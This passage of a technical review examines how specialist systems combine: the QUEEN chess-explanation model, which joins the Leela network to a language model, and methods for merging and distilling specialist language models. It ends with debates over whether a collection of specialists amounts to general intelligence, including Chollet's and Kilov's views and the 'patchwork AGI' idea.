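If the text is about a bishop on d3, for example, most of the weight might go to d3 and the squares the bishop attacks. The gate starts at zero, so the language model at first works exactly as before, and training gradually opens the gate.

These 16 connections are spread through the language model. Early ones use results from Leela's early layers and later ones from its later layers, so the language model can use simple facts about the board as well as Leela's final judgement.

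Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program could generate and check. They also added new words for the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, since "bishop" and "knight" have other meanings in ordinary text. This stage of training changed only the bridge and these new words.

| Stage | Example of a question | Correct answers on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
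| Current moves | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
| Future board | After the bishop moves to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Future moves | After the pawn moves to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

The future questions could involve up to eight moves. Each stage repeated some questions from earlier ones so that the model wouldn't forget them. After this curriculum, the model could keep track of a changing board, which none of Hwang and colleagues' models could do at first. The questions were easier, though, because they usually asked about part of the board instead of the whole position.

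The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol write 15,000 example explanations for training the model, and kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake. The model trained on these examples had a rating of 1782.

### Seven rounds of search and distillation

The researchers then improved the model in seven rounds. Each round started with about 400,000 positions and followed these steps:

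1. The current model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish finds that all three are bad, the researchers replace the worst one with Stockfish's choice.
2. The model analyses the three positions that these moves lead to.
3. If one of those analyses contains a serious mistake, the process starts again from that position.
4. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add ideas of its own.
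5. The researchers discard the new explanation if its main line of play is worse than the one in the model's original analysis. They train the model on the rest.

This method is close to minimax, but with written reasons. Suppose the model evaluates the three resulting positions at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 from the opponent's point of view. The new explanation has to recommend the first move because it leaves the opponent worst off, and it uses the other two analyses to explain why those moves are worse. After training on such explanations, the model can give similar ones without analysing the three positions separately. AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own search, but its network learned to produce numbers rather than explanations.

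The rating started at 1782, rose to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, fell to 2434, then rose to 2559 and 2697. Bhaskar and colleagues rate Leela's network alone at 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

On these figures, QUEEN is 290 points weaker than Leela, the chess network inside it, although the paper doesn't explain how the researchers measured Leela's rating. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This could mean that QUEEN evaluates moves independently, or that it loses some of Leela's information.

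In another experiment, the researchers replaced Sol's examples with explanations built from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. A person had chosen each term of that evaluation, so a program could express each one as a reason, such as "this leaves the pawn on e4 undefended". After three rounds, this version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the original at the same stage.

### What the missing parts show

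Bhaskar and colleagues trained two reduced versions of the first-stage model, which had a rating of 1782, to find out which parts mattered. One received a written list of the pieces and their squares instead of using the Leela network. The other kept the network but skipped the question curriculum.

| First-stage model | Rating | Puzzles where the first move was not a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
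| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without the curriculum | 514 | 1.3% |

The two ratings of 514 are a floor. These versions lost all 32 of their games, and no single Elo rating fits a player who loses every game, because a lower one would always fit better. The two versions differed on the puzzles, where the one with Leela's network but no curriculum did worst. Connecting a strong specialist to a language model did not help until the bridge had been trained to use it.

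Before the seven rounds, removing the Leela engine lowered QUEEN's rating of 1782 by at least 1,268 points. Novaknown puts the loss at 2,183 points because it subtracts 514 from QUEEN's final rating of 2697, but the version rated 514 never went through those rounds. Nobody removed Leela from the finished QUEEN or tested how much the reduced versions would have gained from the seven rounds.

These results also do not show that a language model needs a chess network to play well. Junkin and Nathanson's Llama had none, and they estimated its strength at 2630, though on a different scale. They used far more chess data than the first stage of QUEEN did. Leela's network gave QUEEN chess knowledge from training that others had already done.

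### How strong QUEEN is

QUEEN played 32 games, four against each of eight engines, all from two standard openings. Bhaskar and colleagues give no margin of error, but a standard formula that Kolasani and colleagues use for theirs gives roughly 160 points in either direction for 32 games against these opponents. Draws would make the margin somewhat smaller.

QUEEN's lead of 496 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be chance. The fall from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round could easily be chance, and so could the advantage of the version that learned from Stockfish's old evaluation. The data also can't show whether QUEEN is as strong as a typical grandmaster, whose rating on Lichess is about 2730. QUEEN played no games against people, and the researchers used the known strength of Leela networks to tie the results to the Lichess scale.

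QUEEN is also much smaller than the general models it beat, which the researchers present as an achievement. But it contains a chess network stronger than any of those models, which played without an engine. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would let Sol or Gemini call Leela.

### How good the explanations are

An explanation from QUEEN includes a recommended move, a predicted line of play and a few paragraphs of prose. Stockfish checked the moves. A move counted as a mistake if it reduced the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose from 1 to 5.

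| Measure | QUEEN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: first move not a mistake | 91.6% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Puzzles: no mistake in the whole line | 68.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| Choice of lines to discuss | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Correct use of chess concepts | 2.76 | 3.61 | 3.30 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.98 |

QUEEN's first moves are clearly better, but its advantage almost disappears over a whole line. It's also noticeably worse at describing the ideas behind its moves. For instance, it might call a move a fork when the move doesn't attack two pieces.

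Sol graded its own work along with its competitors', and no human players took part, so the exact scores deserve some caution. But the weakness is real, as a sample explanation in the paper shows. QUEEN recommends a sensible queen move but writes that Black's knight on f8 is "still on its starting square", although knights don't start on f8. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Stockfish can reject an explanation that recommends a bad move, but nothing in the seven rounds rejects false statements about a good move, so these errors can pass from one round to the next.

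QUEEN is still a case of composition. It combines Leela, which can't write a sentence, with SmolLM3, which can't play chess, to produce a strong move with an explanation. Gato's critics had asked for this combination, a chess program that can discuss its moves and the alternatives it rejected. However, the builders had to design the bridge, the questions and the answer format for this one task, and they trained the model on well over a hundred thousand explanations in every round.

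### Beyond chess

In their paper and its appendices, Bhaskar and colleagues report testing QUEEN only on chess, so it's unclear how much of SmolLM3's general ability, such as translation, arithmetic and ordinary conversation, survived. The question curriculum did not change the language model's own weights, but the later stages trained them only on chess explanations, which can damage older skills. There is also no evidence that Leela's network made the language model better at anything besides chess.

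The researchers suggest that the same method could work for robotics, computer use and other games. The bridge could probably connect a language model to other kinds of network, since they adapted it from a system that connects language models to images. The training would be harder to transfer because it relied on a program that could answer questions about any position, exact rules for what happens after each move, and Stockfish, which could judge almost any move reliably.

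Other board games offer much the same conditions. Some computer tasks come close, because a program can often check whether a file exists or a test passes. For a robot picking up a cup, no exact rules describe what happens if its grip slips, and no equivalent of Stockfish can identify the best of three movements. The researchers haven't tried the method on a robot, and they would need a good simulator and a reliable way to judge movements before they could repeat the seven rounds with one.

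## Merging specialists into one language model, 2022 to 2026

QUEEN contains a chess network and a language model, joined by a bridge. When the specialists are all language models of the same design, developers can merge them into one model instead. They usually start from one general model, train separate copies on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then either combine the copies' weights or train another model to imitate the copies.

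The merged model often has a higher average score than any of the specialists, but the average alone shows only that it covers more tasks than each of them. The engine-and-translator router in the introduction also had a higher average than either of its parts.

### Adding up the changes

Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, multiplies the differences between the specialists' weights and the base model's by a number λ and adds them to the base. The following example uses invented numbers to show what can happen, with two weights instead of the billions in a real model.

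| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics specialist | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Coding specialist | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Sum of the differences | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Merged model, λ = ½ | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Merged model, λ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Both specialists increased the first weight by about the same amount. With λ = ½ the merged weight lies between theirs, but with λ = 1 it overshoots both. The specialists changed the second weight in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancel and the merged weight stays close to the base model's. The merged model therefore loses most of what each specialist's training had changed there.

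Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe a popular refinement called TIES. TIES sets the smallest changes to zero, finds the prevailing sign of the remaining changes to each weight, and discards any change with the opposite sign. If the negative sign prevails for the second weight, the two changes no longer cancel, because the merged model keeps the coding specialist's change and drops the mathematics specialist's.

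*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* examines the text as well as the weights. A weight multiplies an input, so it has no effect when that input is zero. Suppose mathematical text produces nonzero inputs only for the first weight, and code only for the second. A merged layer that took its first weight, 0.60, from the mathematics specialist and its second, 0.08, from the coding specialist would then match each specialist exactly on its own kind of text. If both kinds of text produced the same inputs, no choice of weights could match both specialists, and the best compromise would be the average of their weights.

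In the main experiment, the researchers ran the mathematics specialist on 175 of its own answers and the coding specialist on 92 of its own, and recorded the inputs to every layer. They then calculated the weights that brought each merged layer's outputs as close as possible to each specialist's outputs on that specialist's answers. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training.

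The result depended heavily on which answers the researchers used. A few of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated the same text until they reached the length limit, so they made up a much larger share of the text than of the answers. When the researchers included them, the merged model did no better than task arithmetic on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. Without them, it matched the specialist when both ran in the same number format.

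### Learning from several teachers

In the version of distillation that several developers now use, called on-policy distillation, the student practises on its own answers:

1. The student receives a problem, for example in mathematics, and writes an answer.
2. The mathematics specialist reads the answer. At each point, it gives its own probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.
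3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

Programming problems go to the coding specialist, and so on. The usual measure of the difference at each point is

divergence = sum over tokens of: student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04.

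DeepMind's 2015 Atari student model learned from recordings of its teachers' play. A student trained only on its teachers' work sees few of the situations that its own mistakes lead to. On-policy distillation corrects the student in those situations.

### How DeepSeek uses specialists

The Chinese company DeepSeek has come to rely heavily on this approach. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distillation from a single reasoning model, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialists in six domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek also covered writing and general questions. An agentic task takes several steps and usually involves tools, such as a search engine.

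DeepSeek trained every specialist from the same base model, using extensive reinforcement learning. The specialists then wrote answers in their domains, and DeepSeek trained one model on those answers. Models trained this way performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. This is coverage, since one model could do about as well as each specialist in that specialist's own domain.

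For that further training, DeepSeek mixed reasoning, agentic tasks and general helpfulness in a single stage, which reduced forgetting. It replaced this stage with on-policy distillation in its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training one student from more than ten teachers largely avoided the losses common with weight merging and mixed training. This is the developer's own assessment, and a controlled comparison on a much smaller model found little difference between the methods.

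DeepSeek's models also contain "experts" in a different sense. Their design, called mixture of experts, divides part of each layer into many small sections and uses only a few at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers with 384 of these sections in each, or more than 23,000 in total. For every token, each layer uses six of them, plus one that is always active. The model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, so running it takes much less computation than if it used them all.

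The experts in a mixture-of-experts model usually learn together from the same text without assigned subjects, unlike specialists such as a coding model or a chess engine. Each is a fragment of one layer, so it couldn't answer a question alone. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed rule even replaces the learned choice of expert. Engineers can build a mixture of experts from separately trained models, but most well-known systems aren't built that way.

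### Five specialists or one mixed training run

The developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 trained each model on several domains at once, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate specialists and combined them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the two strategies on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

The researchers first trained the model on 14 million example answers. From that common starting point, they used reinforcement learning to make five specialists, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They combined these by on-policy distillation and by several kinds of weight merging. They also trained another copy on all five domains in one mixed run.

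The table gives average scores on the benchmarks for each domain. There are two benchmarks for each domain except tool use, which has one.

| Domain | Before reinforcement learning | That domain's specialist | Five specialists distilled into one | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Coding | 54.0 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 59.9 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 30.4 |
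| Following instructions | 59.0 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| Using tools | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

The distilled model and the mixed model performed about equally well, and both beat the specialists in every domain except coding. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that five domains were too many for one small model.

Mixed training took 10,050 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with about 15,800 for the five specialists and another 1,450 for the distillation. When the researchers shortened the specialists' training so that both strategies used a similar amount of computing, mixed training was ahead by an average of 4.15 points. Merging makes more sense when the specialists already exist or when different teams need to work separately.

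TIES, a weight-merging method, did almost as well as distillation, averaging 61.0 over all nine benchmarks compared with 61.6. A plain average of the five specialists' weights reached only 53.7, up from 48.0 before reinforcement learning. The smaller gain is expected, because a plain average applies each specialist's changes at one fifth of their strength.

Mixed training weakened the model's ability to judge its own solutions, an ability the nine benchmarks didn't measure. In a separate test, each model had to judge whether its own solutions were correct after reading the full reasoning. The starting model scored 83.3, the weight-merged model 82.3 and the distilled model 81.0, but the mixed model scored only 58.1. Interference between domains may have damaged this ability, which no one was training.

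### Merging compared with choosing the right specialist

A simple test of whether merging adds anything is to compare the merged model with a router that always sends each question to the specialist in its domain. The router's average score can be calculated from the specialists' published results.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both based on the language model Olmo 3 7B. The merged model averaged 61.1 over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the coding specialist. The table below lists the merged model next to the five-domain Qwen3 models.

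| Combined model | Its average score | Router with the same specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, least-squares merging | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3, on-policy distillation | 61.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3, mixed training | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3, TIES | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3, task arithmetic | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3, plain average | 53.7 | 60.2 |

The merged Olmo model had a higher average score than either specialist, but the router would have beaten it. Each specialist is weak in the other's domain, which lowers its average, while the merged model is fairly good at both. The specialist for the domain being tested beat the merged model on five of the seven benchmarks, tied with it on one and lost to it on one. The merged model's higher average therefore reflects coverage of both domains, though merging took only a few hours of computing per specialist and no training.

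The best Qwen3 models beat the router by one or two points, but this doesn't show that they exceed the limit of coverage. The introduction defined that limit by individual questions, whereas the router chooses a specialist by domain. The coding specialist may solve a mathematics problem that the mathematics specialist gets wrong, and a model that also solves it hasn't gone beyond what its parts could do.

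*To Mix or To Merge* compares the questions that each combined model newly solved with those that at least one specialist newly solved. The overlap was large, especially in mathematics. The weight-merged model mostly had the specialists' abilities, while the distilled and mixed models differed from them more. The researchers take this greater difference as a sign of new abilities, but some of it must be chance, because a language model often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

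The same study also contains the closest example of composition. Training on mathematics or coding alone barely changed the tool-use score, which stayed between 50 and 51. The tool specialist scored 59.1, which rose to 61.5 when it was merged with the mathematics specialist and 62.3 when it was merged with the coding specialist. The researchers suggest that reasoning skills help with tools only once a model knows how to use them. If so, the two skills interact, but the gain is small, the tool specialist could already do most of the tasks, and merging it with the science specialist slightly lowered its score.

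The merged Olmo model solved a geometry problem that the mathematics specialist failed to solve. The specialist ran into a contradiction and started repeating a sentence, but the merged model didn't get stuck. The researchers had removed looping answers like this from the material they used for merging, so the merged model may have succeeded because it lacked this fault, rather than because it used any knowledge of programming.

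Like Gato's tasks, the benchmarks in these two studies mostly test one domain at a time, so they are weak evidence about composition. Researchers could test composition better by merging a mathematics specialist with a model trained in a language the specialist handles poorly, then giving the merged model mathematics problems in that language.

### Merging models found in the wild

In the studies above, a single team trained each set of specialists from the same starting point and gave each specialist a clear job. Hitit and colleagues instead merged models that other people had trained for various purposes and published. They took 12 such versions of each of four base models, merged random selections of 2 to 12 versions of the same base model, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks.

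Hitit and colleagues tested whether six merging methods could produce a model better than every version that went into it. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six, did so reliably, and the improvement was generally less than 1%. TIES and the newer methods mostly stayed close to the base model.

The study's settings may explain part of TIES's poor result. TIES divided the combined change by the number of models and then multiplied it by 0.1. With 12 models, each surviving change had less than a hundredth of its original strength, so the merged model could differ little from the base. Task arithmetic added every change in full. Even so, the best result was modest, which suggests that the success of carefully prepared specialists doesn't extend to every collection of models that share a base.

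Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, examined how much each additional specialist helps. They trained specialists in nine subjects (five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming) and evaluated 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Their measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text in these subjects better. For a given size of model, the average loss followed

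loss = floor + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, and A and b are constants fitted to the results. Most of the benefit came from the first five or six. If b is zero, for example, going from one specialist to five brings 90% of the improvement that going from one to nine would bring. Larger models had a lower floor and usually needed fewer specialists to get close to it.

The theory behind the formula also explains why there is a floor. Each specialist's change to the weights has a part that all the specialists share and a part that varies between them. Averaging more changes shrinks the varying part, just as averaging more measurements reduces random error. Adding specialists of the same kind therefore brings the merged model closer to the base model plus the average change, but not beyond it.

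Wang and colleagues found that merging came close to training one model on all nine subjects. They measured this by loss, which shows only how well a model predicts text. Merging used very little computing, though this can't include training the specialists. The answers in the training data all came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, so every specialist learned its style as well as a subject. That style may account for part of the change the specialists have in common.

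### Whether one skill improves others

If learning one skill makes a model better at others, the model could become more general without merging. The researchers tested each Olmo and Qwen3 specialist both within and outside its own domain, which allows a direct comparison. These are average scores on the mathematics and coding benchmarks in the two studies.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
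| Olmo 3 base model | 26.2 | 45.0 |
| Trained on mathematics | 56.9 | 66.9 |
| Trained on coding | 44.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after example answers | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 74.0 | 57.1 |
| Trained further on coding | 58.4 | 61.9 |

Training Olmo on code improved its mathematics score by almost 18 points, more than half the improvement from training on mathematics. Training it on mathematics improved its coding about two thirds as much as training on code did. Both gains are transfer as the introduction defines it.

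The main objection follows from Hwang and colleagues' conclusion about chess that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do. A base model, trained to continue text, may be able to solve a problem but not do so reliably. Training on either mathematics or code could teach it to work step by step, stay on the problem and finish with a clear answer. Those habits would improve its scores on both kinds of test, even if it learned nothing about mathematics from code.

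The Qwen3 results fit this objection. That model had already learned from 14 million examples how to answer questions, and its cross-domain gains were smaller. Training on code produced less than a quarter of the mathematics specialist's improvement in mathematics, and training on mathematics produced about two fifths of the coding specialist's improvement in coding. The comparison between the studies isn't exact, because the models and benchmarks differ.

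Another result in *To Mix or To Merge* supports the same conclusion. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score on AIME 2024 from 56.0 to 67.8, a bigger gain than coding or science training produced. The training data was ordinary conversations with added instructions, which probably didn't teach the model much competition mathematics. It probably became better at using mathematics it had already learned.

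Some of the transfer may work differently. The mathematics specialist scored higher on the science benchmarks than the science specialist, mainly because of one difficult test, where it led by 58.5 to 53.8. The researchers think this test depends more on logical reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. If so, the two subjects share a skill, and mathematics may be better training for it.

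The small Qwen model from ChessArena also improved at programming, mathematics and logic after training on chess, which leaves the same question open. The training included written discussions as well as games, so the improvement could come from chess, from practice at reasoning in writing, or from better use of existing knowledge. Comparing it with a control model given the same amount of training on another subject would help to separate these explanations, as would giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If the original model sometimes found the answers that the trained model finds regularly, the training would mostly have made existing abilities more reliable.

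### One general base model

The biggest difference from chess engines is that the specialists in nearly all these experiments were trained from one general model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model was trained on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents before specialist training began. A "mathematics specialist" made from such a model can still write programs and answer questions about history, whereas Stockfish cannot process language.

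Specialist training can also change a model very little. In the Olmo models, reinforcement learning moved each weight by only about one step of the 16-bit number format in which the developers released the models. Merging two such specialists combines small adjustments to a model that already had broad abilities. Such a merge is good evidence that one model can hold several improvements at once, but not that joining narrow systems makes them general.

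In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) converted general language models to xLSTM, a design that needs less computation. They trained four specialists from each general model, one for mathematics, one for science and engineering, one for code and one for following instructions, then merged the four by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Merging preserved most of the skill in mathematics and code. The version based on Llama followed instructions considerably better than the instruction specialist had, but both versions became worse at difficult science questions.

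Hauzenberger and colleagues point out that researchers can improve one specialist and merge again without retraining the others. But apart from a few tests where the students beat their teacher, merging them restored the range of abilities that the teacher already had.

Merging becomes much less effective when the models don't match. In *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut larger specialists down to the shape of a smaller general model, Qwen2.5-3B, and mixed 0.5% to 2.5% of their weights into it. With a specialist in ranking search results, the smaller model's average score on that task rose from 13.75 to 15.17. Mixing in the same proportion of random noise raised it to 14.52, so more than half of the gain didn't require a specialist. With a coding specialist, the better of the paper's two methods raised the score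 from 58.6 to 60.2, while noise lowered it.

Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining gains to structure that related Qwen models share. A chess network shares no such structure with a language model. Distillation from a chess engine is still possible, but not token by token, because that method needs a teacher that can read the student's whole answer and give a probability for each next token.

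## Whether a collection of specialists counts as general intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Merging can put the skills of many specialists into one model. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and therefore about how many skills would make that model generally intelligent. Some count the tasks a system can do, while others consider how efficiently it learns new tasks or how few ideas it needs to solve many problems.

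### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase a program's skill by writing knowledge into it or giving it more data to learn from. Deep Blue's developers relied mostly on written-in knowledge, while AlphaZero's relied mostly on data. The strength of these programs shows how much their developers put in, but not whether the programs could learn anything else.

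Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This depends on what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much it practised (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from anything it or its developers had prepared for (the generalisation difficulty). Leaving out the weights for different tasks and levels of skill, his formula takes the average, over a range of tasks, of

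generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

If two programs become equally good at equally unfamiliar tasks, but one needs twice as much built-in knowledge and practice, that one scores half as high.

The definition also explains why chess once looked like a good test. People have to learn chess, and they do so using abilities that are useful for many other things, so a person's chess strength is some evidence of general ability. A program can reach the same strength without those abilities, so the inference doesn't hold for machines. Newell, Shaw and Simon applied it to machines in 1958, when they expected a successful chess machine to contain the core of human intellectual effort.

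By Chollet's standard, adding a specialist to a system doesn't make it more intelligent. A language model that can call Stockfish plays better chess, but Stockfish's knowledge counts among the model's priors, and the model is no better at learning a new game. AlphaZero's training method does better by this standard than any of the networks it produces, because the method can learn several games, though it needs millions of practice games for each.

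*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge who learns new things slowly may still be very good at deciding a hard case.

Chollet also created a benchmark, ARC, with puzzles that are easy for people and need almost no outside knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds that definitions based on performance may be loose enough that existing systems already pass, while Chollet's may be so tight that the benchmark measures skill at only one kind of puzzle.

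### Compact ideas

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also reject a simple count of skills, but they look at how a system represents what it knows. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for a system that solves a broad range of problems with compact descriptions, which leave out most detail but still predict what will happen. Engineers, for example, can use quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without following each molecule.

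Their main example is the inverse-square law, by which an effect weakens with the square of the distance:

strength = constant / distance²

Gravity, the force between electric charges, and the intensity of sound and light as they spread all follow the inverse-square law, so each is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. Someone who understands the law in one of these fields can apply it to another with small changes.

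A pocket calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". A growing collection of calculators does "more with more", whereas mathematicians do "more with less" by explaining many things with a few ideas.

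This standard requires evidence of how a system works internally as well as how it behaves. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which might be a compact model of the game. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves.

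The evidence for look-ahead in Leela's chess network is stronger, because Jenner and colleagues changed the network's intermediate results and found that its move preferences changed. But that ability is still useful only for chess. Richard Korf showed the kind of intelligence Krakauer and colleagues have in mind when he adapted iterative deepening from games to sliding puzzles. That intelligence was Korf's, because he made the connection himself rather than getting it from a chess program.

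The standard's weakness is that it has no threshold. Krakauer and colleagues list signs of emergence, such as compression and generalisation, but don't say how compact an idea must be or how many problems it must solve. They call emergent intelligence an unproven feature of language models, and it's hard to tell what result would prove it.

### Kilov's archipelago of experts

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that most human intelligence would fail this test too. He says Krakauer and colleagues view language models as "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", but they used the phrase, in the singular, about mathematicians. Kilov still disagrees with them, because he thinks such an assemblage could be generally intelligent.

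Kilov argues that human experts rely mostly on large stores of patterns from one narrow field, and that these patterns rarely transfer. Since people still call experts intelligent, he says, they should say the same of a machine with millions of isolated modules, one diagnosing eye diseases, another planning deliveries, another reading contracts. He calls this an "archipelago of experts", meaning separate skills with only weak connections between them.

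The evidence comes from a 1980 psychology experiment in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the story was part of an apparently unrelated memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution.

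That result supports Kilov, but the same research counts against him too. When the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another. People often fail to notice an analogy, but many can carry an idea from warfare to medicine once someone points it out, whereas a chess engine couldn't use such a hint at all.

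Kilov's chess evidence includes William Chase and Herbert Simon's finding that experts remember positions from real games much better than novices, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. This is good evidence that chess memory depends on familiar patterns. Their experiments tested recall, though, and a player who can't memorise a strange position may still find a good move in it. People who are strong at standard chess are usually strong at Fischer random chess too, even though the shuffled starting position makes their opening knowledge useless.

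Kilov also cites a study of surgeons in which neither years of practice nor the number of keyhole operations predicted scores on a virtual-reality simulator, and only earlier practice on that simulator did. But he reports that simulator scores poorly predict performance in real operations. The simulator may therefore test something quite different from surgery, in which case the surgeons' scores show little about transfer between similar skills.

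Kilov's example of human and computer teams is a contest Kasparov organised in 1998, in which the players could use computers. Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's dominance rested mainly on recognising patterns and calculating quickly, both of which a machine could take over.

Six games against one opponent are weak evidence. Calculation is also a single procedure that a player can use in any position, including one nobody has seen before, rather than a store of separate patterns. If the computers took away Kasparov's advantage in calculation, part of his skill was less like an archipelago than Kilov suggests.

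Some of Kilov's other examples have a similar gap between the finding and the conclusion.

| Experts | Finding | What the finding alone doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologists | They diagnosed heart cases poorly | Whether they did better than people with no medical training |
| Radiologists | They were no better than others at finding a character in a crowded picture | Whether they would learn to read a new kind of scan faster |
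| Bridge players | Better players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary rule changes | Who would play better after some practice |
| Accountants | Experts had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one | How long the difference lasted |

Kilov accepts that some scientists do find unifying ideas, but suspects that those who do so repeatedly may just be lucky. He compares them to people tossing coins, writing that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 207, which strengthens his point, because chance produces impressive records more often than he thought. But the comparison shows only that luck could explain repeated success, not that it does.

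### Learning a new domain

Even if all of Kilov's evidence were sound, it would be about skills people have already learned. The neurologist who reads heart scans badly could have become a heart specialist, and could probably still retrain as one. General ability, on Chollet's definition, is what allows the same person to learn either job, and a fixed collection of modules lacks it, however large the collection is.

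Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy before he co-founded DeepMind, made a similar comparison between Kasparov and Deep Blue. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) transcribes, he recalled that the 1997 match left him more impressed with Kasparov's mind than with the machine, because Kasparov could compete with a supercomputer at chess and also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car.

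Kilov treats the skills of a person and a machine as equivalent without considering how each acquired them. Kasparov learned chess, languages, politics and driving with a single brain, whereas Deep Blue's engineers would have had to build each new skill themselves. Kilov could reply that these are just more islands, and that people learn new fields slowly, by accumulating knowledge of each one, but that difference would remain.

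A collection of specialists could also include a system that builds new specialists, like the service in Drexler's model that develops other services. That would answer the objection. The collection's generality would then come mainly from the part that learns, and the number of specialists it started with would matter much less.

The connections between skills also matter. A surgeon can describe an operation to a frightened patient in ordinary words, which takes surgical knowledge, language and some understanding of other people at once. Isolated modules could cover all these subjects and still fail at this. The engine-and-translator system in the introduction failed on a chess problem in French for the same reason. Kilov shows that human skills transfer less than people assume, but this doesn't show that people can't combine them.

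### Agents that are general only as a group

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. It argues that AGI may first appear in a group of closely connected AI agents, none of which is general alone, and calls such a group "patchwork AGI".

Their example is a financial report. Agent A divides the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

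The argument for expecting this is partly economic. The largest models cost too much for most tasks, so companies have a reason to use cheaper, specialised agents, with systems that send each task to the right one. Common communication standards make this easier by letting agents find and use the skills of agents that other companies built.

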